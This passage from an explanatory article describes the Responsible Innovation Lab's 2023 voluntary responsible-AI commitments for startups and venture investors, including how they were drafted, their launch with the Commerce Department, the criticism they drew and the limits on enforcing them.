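They also encouraged their followers to attend RIL's next summit, EDGES, in San Francisco that September. The 2022 summit had drawn hundreds of people and included a session on inclusive prosperity. *EDGES by RIL* advertised a small, invitation-only gathering where founders would talk about hard decisions, with sessions on AI, geopolitics and managing risk in regulated markets. The speakers included Matt Rogers, co-founder of the food-waste company Mill, and the general counsel of Hippocratic AI, which Taneja had co-founded. Founders may well speak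 more candidly at a small private meeting, but it does less to spread a norm through an industry.

RIL still existed in mid-2026, when Impala listed it as tax-exempt and eligible for deductible gifts. It began 2025 with enough money for about 16 months at its 2024 rate of spending, without new grants. However, tax status is weak evidence of activity, and EDGES is the latest RIL program with a firm date.

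## The 2023 AI commitments and the dispute over them

In April 2023, RIL began writing guidance on artificial intelligence for startups and their investors. Earlier that year, Taneja had called for guardrails on AI in a Washington Post opinion piece with Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation. General Catalyst's *GC on AI* lists the piece among the firm's early writing on the subject. The practical case for the project was that startups could not simply copy large companies. Four of Taneja's colleagues argued in General Catalyst's *A Manifesto for Responsible AI* (2023) that what is feasible for Google and Facebook may not be feasible for an early-stage startup. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to RIL, told Confino that large companies have whole teams for responsible AI, including people with PhDs in the subject, and young companies do not.

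RIL also thought that other efforts at self-regulation had left out startups. In the best-known example, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023). These pledges came too late to have prompted RIL's work in April, but they made the gap easy to explain, because thousands of startups had made no such promises.

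### The working group

RIL's core working group met weekly through the summer. Its members included Liane Lovitt, a policy analyst at Anthropic; Chloé Bakalar, Meta's chief ethicist; Paula Goldman, who was responsible for the ethical use of technology at Salesforce; and Navrina Singh, the founder of Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI systems. The dean of MIT's computing college and a former chief technology officer of the United States were also members. OpenAI had nobody in the core group, but RIL reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the effort and were "actively contributing" to the draft. It did not describe what OpenAI contributed.

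The group's members knew the subject well, but few were in the same position as the founders they were writing for. Most of the startups in the group built AI as their main business and employed experts that an ordinary startup lacks. Two members' companies, Credo AI and Arthur, also sold tools for the kind of checking the group would recommend, and both later signed the commitments.

RIL planned to publish supporting tools and recommendations for regulation along with the guidance, and to open the draft to comment in September.

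### The five commitments

Signatories promise to secure support for responsible AI inside their organisation, to be transparent, to forecast risks and benefits, to audit and test their products, and to keep improving them. The AI protocol, a 15-page guide, explains how. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) quotes a further promise by investors to "make reasonable efforts to" consult the commitments when considering an investment in an AI startup, foster responsible practices across their portfolios, and encourage the companies they fund to sign.

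Suppose a company of ten people sells landlords a program that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency, using a language model rented from a larger developer. The example is hypothetical, but it follows the protocol's steps as Sherry described them in *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, written for the business magazine Inc.

The company first sets up a regular meeting of people from every part of the business, which RIL calls a Responsible AI Key Stakeholder Forum. Bansal justified the forum by saying that risks grow when departments do not talk to each other. This company has ten people in one room and hardly any departments, so it gains less from the forum than a company with 200 employees would. Still, the person who answers the support line may know something the engineers do not, such as that tenants who write in broken English seem to wait longer for repairs.

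Next, the company forecasts risks and benefits. It considers how reliable and secure the model is, whether it is biased, what data it learned from, and whether it fits the company's values. Landlords might fix dangerous faults sooner, but the program might rank a gas leak as minor if the tenant describes the smell vaguely. The company can say little about the training data because the developer has not disclosed it. Taneja had this problem in mind when he told Axios that every company would soon be using models that are "effectively black boxes".

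The team then tests the program by writing pairs of requests that report the same fault, one in fluent English and one in broken English, and comparing their rankings. It also deliberately tries to make the program fail, which engineers call red teaming. The protocol recommends monitoring for errors, involving people in decisions, and limiting uses beyond the intended one. So an employee reads every request that the program ranks as low priority, and the company's contract forbids landlords from using the rankings to decide whose lease to renew.

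After testing, the company publishes a statement of how it uses AI, what could go wrong and what it is doing about it. For each new version, it also publishes a model card, a short document describing what the model is for and how the company checked its safety. RIL lists transparency second, but Sherry puts it fourth, which makes more sense for the model card because a company cannot report test results before it has them. RIL's later outline of the steps, in Adams's *A better way to build*, describes disclosing "appropriate information", which leaves companies a lot of room. For example, the landlords' supplier could report that it had tested for language bias without saying how much it found.

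Under the last commitment, the company keeps collecting complaints from tenants and landlords, repeating its tests when the developer changes the rented model, and telling customers what it has fixed.

A small team could do most of this in a few weeks, and the paired requests alone might keep someone from spending January without heating. The decision is harder if requests in broken English still rank lower after two rounds of fixes and a large customer is waiting. The commitments are general and set no pass mark, so the founders have to decide whether to release the program when the customer's money gives them a reason to do so.

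### From the first report to the launch

Axios broke the news of the framework on 27 September 2023, when it was still in draft but dozens of firms had reportedly signed it. Taneja discussed it on stage at a Fortune conference on 3 October. By then RIL was naming some of the signatories, but a spokesperson told Confino that others had asked to remain anonymous.

At the end of October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its mandatory evaluations applied only to companies building the most powerful models, as InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) noted, so they did not cover most startups. RIL launched the commitments and the protocol in San Francisco on 14 November with the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist. She said the country could not rely on commitments from the biggest AI companies alone. She took no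 questions from the press and then joined investors and founders for a closed discussion, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Government Technology.

Several journalists overstated the government's role. Confino reported that the US government would "enter into a voluntary agreement" with venture firms, and Sherry wrote that RIL had partnered with the Commerce Department to develop the protocol. But a senior department official told Axios that the department had "provided feedback" to RIL about its priorities, and Raimondo credited the private sector with the result. In December, Axios corrected *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) to make clear that the department had worked with RIL on the guidelines but was not part of RIL. The commitments were therefore promises by private organisations, made after consulting the government. The government encouraged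 the commitments but promised the signatories nothing in return.

The department and the investors did not quite want the same thing either. The Commerce official called voluntary commitments "a bridge to regulation". Axios reported that the effort was also meant to head off regulation from above, which some investors feared would hurt their returns. At a Washington Post event, Taneja said he saw the subject as less about regulation than about governance, self-regulation and trust, MeriTalk reported. The signatories also differed among themselves. In Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol*, Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners said "this is not regulation", while Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital expected the group's work to lead to regulation that would keep the technology safe and help it advance.

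### How many signed

Reports of the launch differ on how many organisations signed. Axios counted 35 investors. Taneja announced more than 35 venture firms and more than 15 other companies, or at least 50 signatories in total. Venture Daily, writing the next day, and PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site, both reported more than 40 venture firms. Axios's figure agrees with Taneja's because it leaves out the companies. The figure of more than 40 is either a slightly later count or one that includes organisations that are not venture firms. Taneja's own list of examples included venture firms, AI companies such as Inflection AI, and the Ford Foundation.

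By February 2024, more than 100 venture funds "and others in the technology industry" had signed the commitments, according to *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That is about twice the combined total at the launch, but the alert does not count investors and companies separately.

### The technologists' objections

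Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not". His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that autumn, had already described a long campaign against technology under names such as "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Other investors joined in, and one founder thanked RIL for a useful list of people not to take money from. The Information later described a "loud chorus of jeers" at Taneja's approach from his peers.

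There were some arguments behind the mockery. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* mainly criticized vague definitions, a limited approach to testing and a general lack of optimism about technology. The last complaint is the weakest, because forecasting benefits is part of the third commitment and Taneja had said at the launch that AI would transform the world for the better. The complaint about vagueness is fair. RIL could answer that the protocol is more specific than the commitments, but signatories promised to keep the commitments, and the protocol is only advice on how to do so.

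PYMNTS reported that some founders cancelled meetings with investors because they thought statements like RIL's endangered open-source AI and contributed to regulatory capture. Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to use and modify, so they cannot control what others do with them. Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape rules to suit themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. RIL had focused on startups partly to prevent this, so that the largest companies would not be the only ones with a say in future rules.

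Taneja replied the next day. He defended open source as important for competition and security, agreed that bad regulation was a danger, and promised better ways for the government to hear from founders who had no office in Washington. He also stressed, correctly, that internal governance is different from regulation. Nothing in the five commitments forbids a company to publish its model. But the founders were worried about what might follow from the commitments, and a Commerce official had just called such commitments a bridge to regulation. Taneja could speak for his own intentions, but he had no control over what the department did next.

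He argued more broadly that fighting Washington would backfire. At the launch, he wrote that Biden's order so far consisted mostly of reporting requirements, but that it could turn into rules that slowed innovation and made American companies less competitive. Investors would be able to influence those rules by working with officials, whereas denouncing the order would leave that work to others. This strategy is sensible if regulation is coming anyway, but otherwise the investors may be helping to bring it about. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz took the opposite approach and announced donations to members of Congress who shared its enthusiasm for technology. Axios pointed out that both camps were venture capitalists, whose incentives were closer than the feud suggested, and that declaring one's values is also a way to attract founders.

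Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made the most precise objection. The fourth commitment is to audit and test "to ensure product safety", and Howard said that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to is likely to make things less safe. He has a point about "ensure", because a model that can write anything has far more possible uses than its developer can test. This applies to a signatory like Inflection AI, which built such models, but much less to the imaginary repair program, which can be tested on the one job it does. Taneja's reply, as PYMNTS summarised it, did not address this. Bansal came closer when he told Sherry that "there's no such thing as perfect" and that companies should meet a baseline before they release a product. RIL would have done better to write a baseline into the commitment.

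Critics also said that venture investors are poorly equipped to audit AI models. They probably are, but under the pledge the companies do the auditing and investors only have to ask about it. Still, an investor who cannot judge the answers will not learn much from them.

### Who would enforce the pledge

Journalists focused on enforcement. InvestmentNews noted that the standards were not binding and that investors and startups would have to police themselves. Axios added that a venture firm usually does not control the companies it invests in, though several firms together may hold a majority of the shares. Bansal answered that founders would watch whether their investors kept their promises, "and vice versa".

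This would work only if each side could see what the other was doing and had a reason to object. An investor with a board seat can see much of what a company does, but a founder sees much less of how an investor chooses companies. A founder who hopes to raise more money from the same firm is also unlikely to accuse it of ignoring its principles. Customers are a more promising source of pressure. Bansal told Axios that trust would lead to scale, and Farshchi said that his firm wanted people to feel comfortable enough with AI to adopt it widely. A hospital or a bank can refuse to buy a product until it has seen the test results, though it would probably do so even without the pledge.

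Investors have the most power over a startup before they invest, but RIL asked them only to make reasonable efforts to consult the commitments at that stage. An investor could read them, find that a startup had tested nothing, and invest anyway without breaking its word. Zieger had wanted investors to turn such companies away.

### Amnesty's scorecards

In December 2023, Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published a study of whether large investors in generative AI check for harm to human rights. They assessed the ten largest venture firms with at least one such investment, and two accelerators, which train and fund very young startups. They searched the investors' public statements and wrote to all 12 twice, but none replied. Each investor could earn up to 16 points on eight questions. Nine scored zero, while the accelerator Techstars scored 12, Insight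 Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6.

The scorecards mention RIL by name. Amnesty International gave Insight and General Catalyst one point each under responsible investment policy for signing the AI commitments. General Catalyst received another point for working with RIL to support its portfolio companies, although the firm had given no details of the support. Without its connection to RIL, General Catalyst would have scored no more than 4.

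General Catalyst may have deserved more credit for disclosure than it received. Amnesty's researchers wrote that the firm had disclosed nothing about whether it considers responsible technology before investing. But General Catalyst had written in its April manifesto that its values guided every discussion about investing in AI companies, and had listed questions it asks first, including what might go wrong as the company grows. The firm did not say whether it had ever declined a deal because of the answers.

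Bessemer Venture Partners is a more awkward case for RIL because it was one of the charter's original members, yet 18 months later Amnesty could find no public statement from it about responsible technology. The study covers what investors publish, so Bessemer may do more in private. The study also came out only a month after the AI commitments, too soon to judge their effect.

### What signatories did afterwards

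General Catalyst soon cited its signature when asking for government help. On 6 December 2023, Teresa Carlson, representing the firm, told a Senate forum on AI and national security that it was among the first signatories and that Taneja chaired RIL (Carlson, 2023, *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*). She asked the government to help lower the cost of computing power, and said that the firm did not make such requests "without offering our own commitments". Taneja had recommended this kind of cooperation with Washington. Her statement also suggests that critics who saw the pledge as a way of winning favour there were partly right.

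Radical Ventures, an AI investor, has the most detailed risk framework of any known signatory. Morris and Rosenberg explain in *Underwriting Responsible AI* that the firm lists the ways a startup's technology could cause social harm, break the law or fail technically, and scores each by likelihood and severity. The framework then suggests remedies, so that the investors can check whether the startup will be able to afford them. Radical based the framework on its existing process and published it for other firms.

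However, Radical probably did not do this because of RIL. It seems to have signed a pledge to do what it was already doing. On 1 November 2023, two weeks before the launch, RIL's summary of the week's news included a "VC framework for AI investing" that was almost certainly Radical's.

Adams names one startup that put parts of the protocol into practice, Humanitas, which makes AI tools for nonprofits. Its chief executive was due to describe the experience at a conference session with Bansal. Three months after the launch, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler predicted much wider effects, with investors demanding risk forecasts, testing plans and evidence of governance from startups.

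Web searches for RIL, the protocol and the signatories found no audit published under the commitments, no investment contract that includes them, and no firm that has withdrawn. RIL's newsletter has no progress report either. The searches did not systematically cover news from 2025 and 2026, so later evidence may exist. Some signatories may also have changed how they invest without announcing it, since an investor could keep the whole pledge without publishing anything about its decisions.
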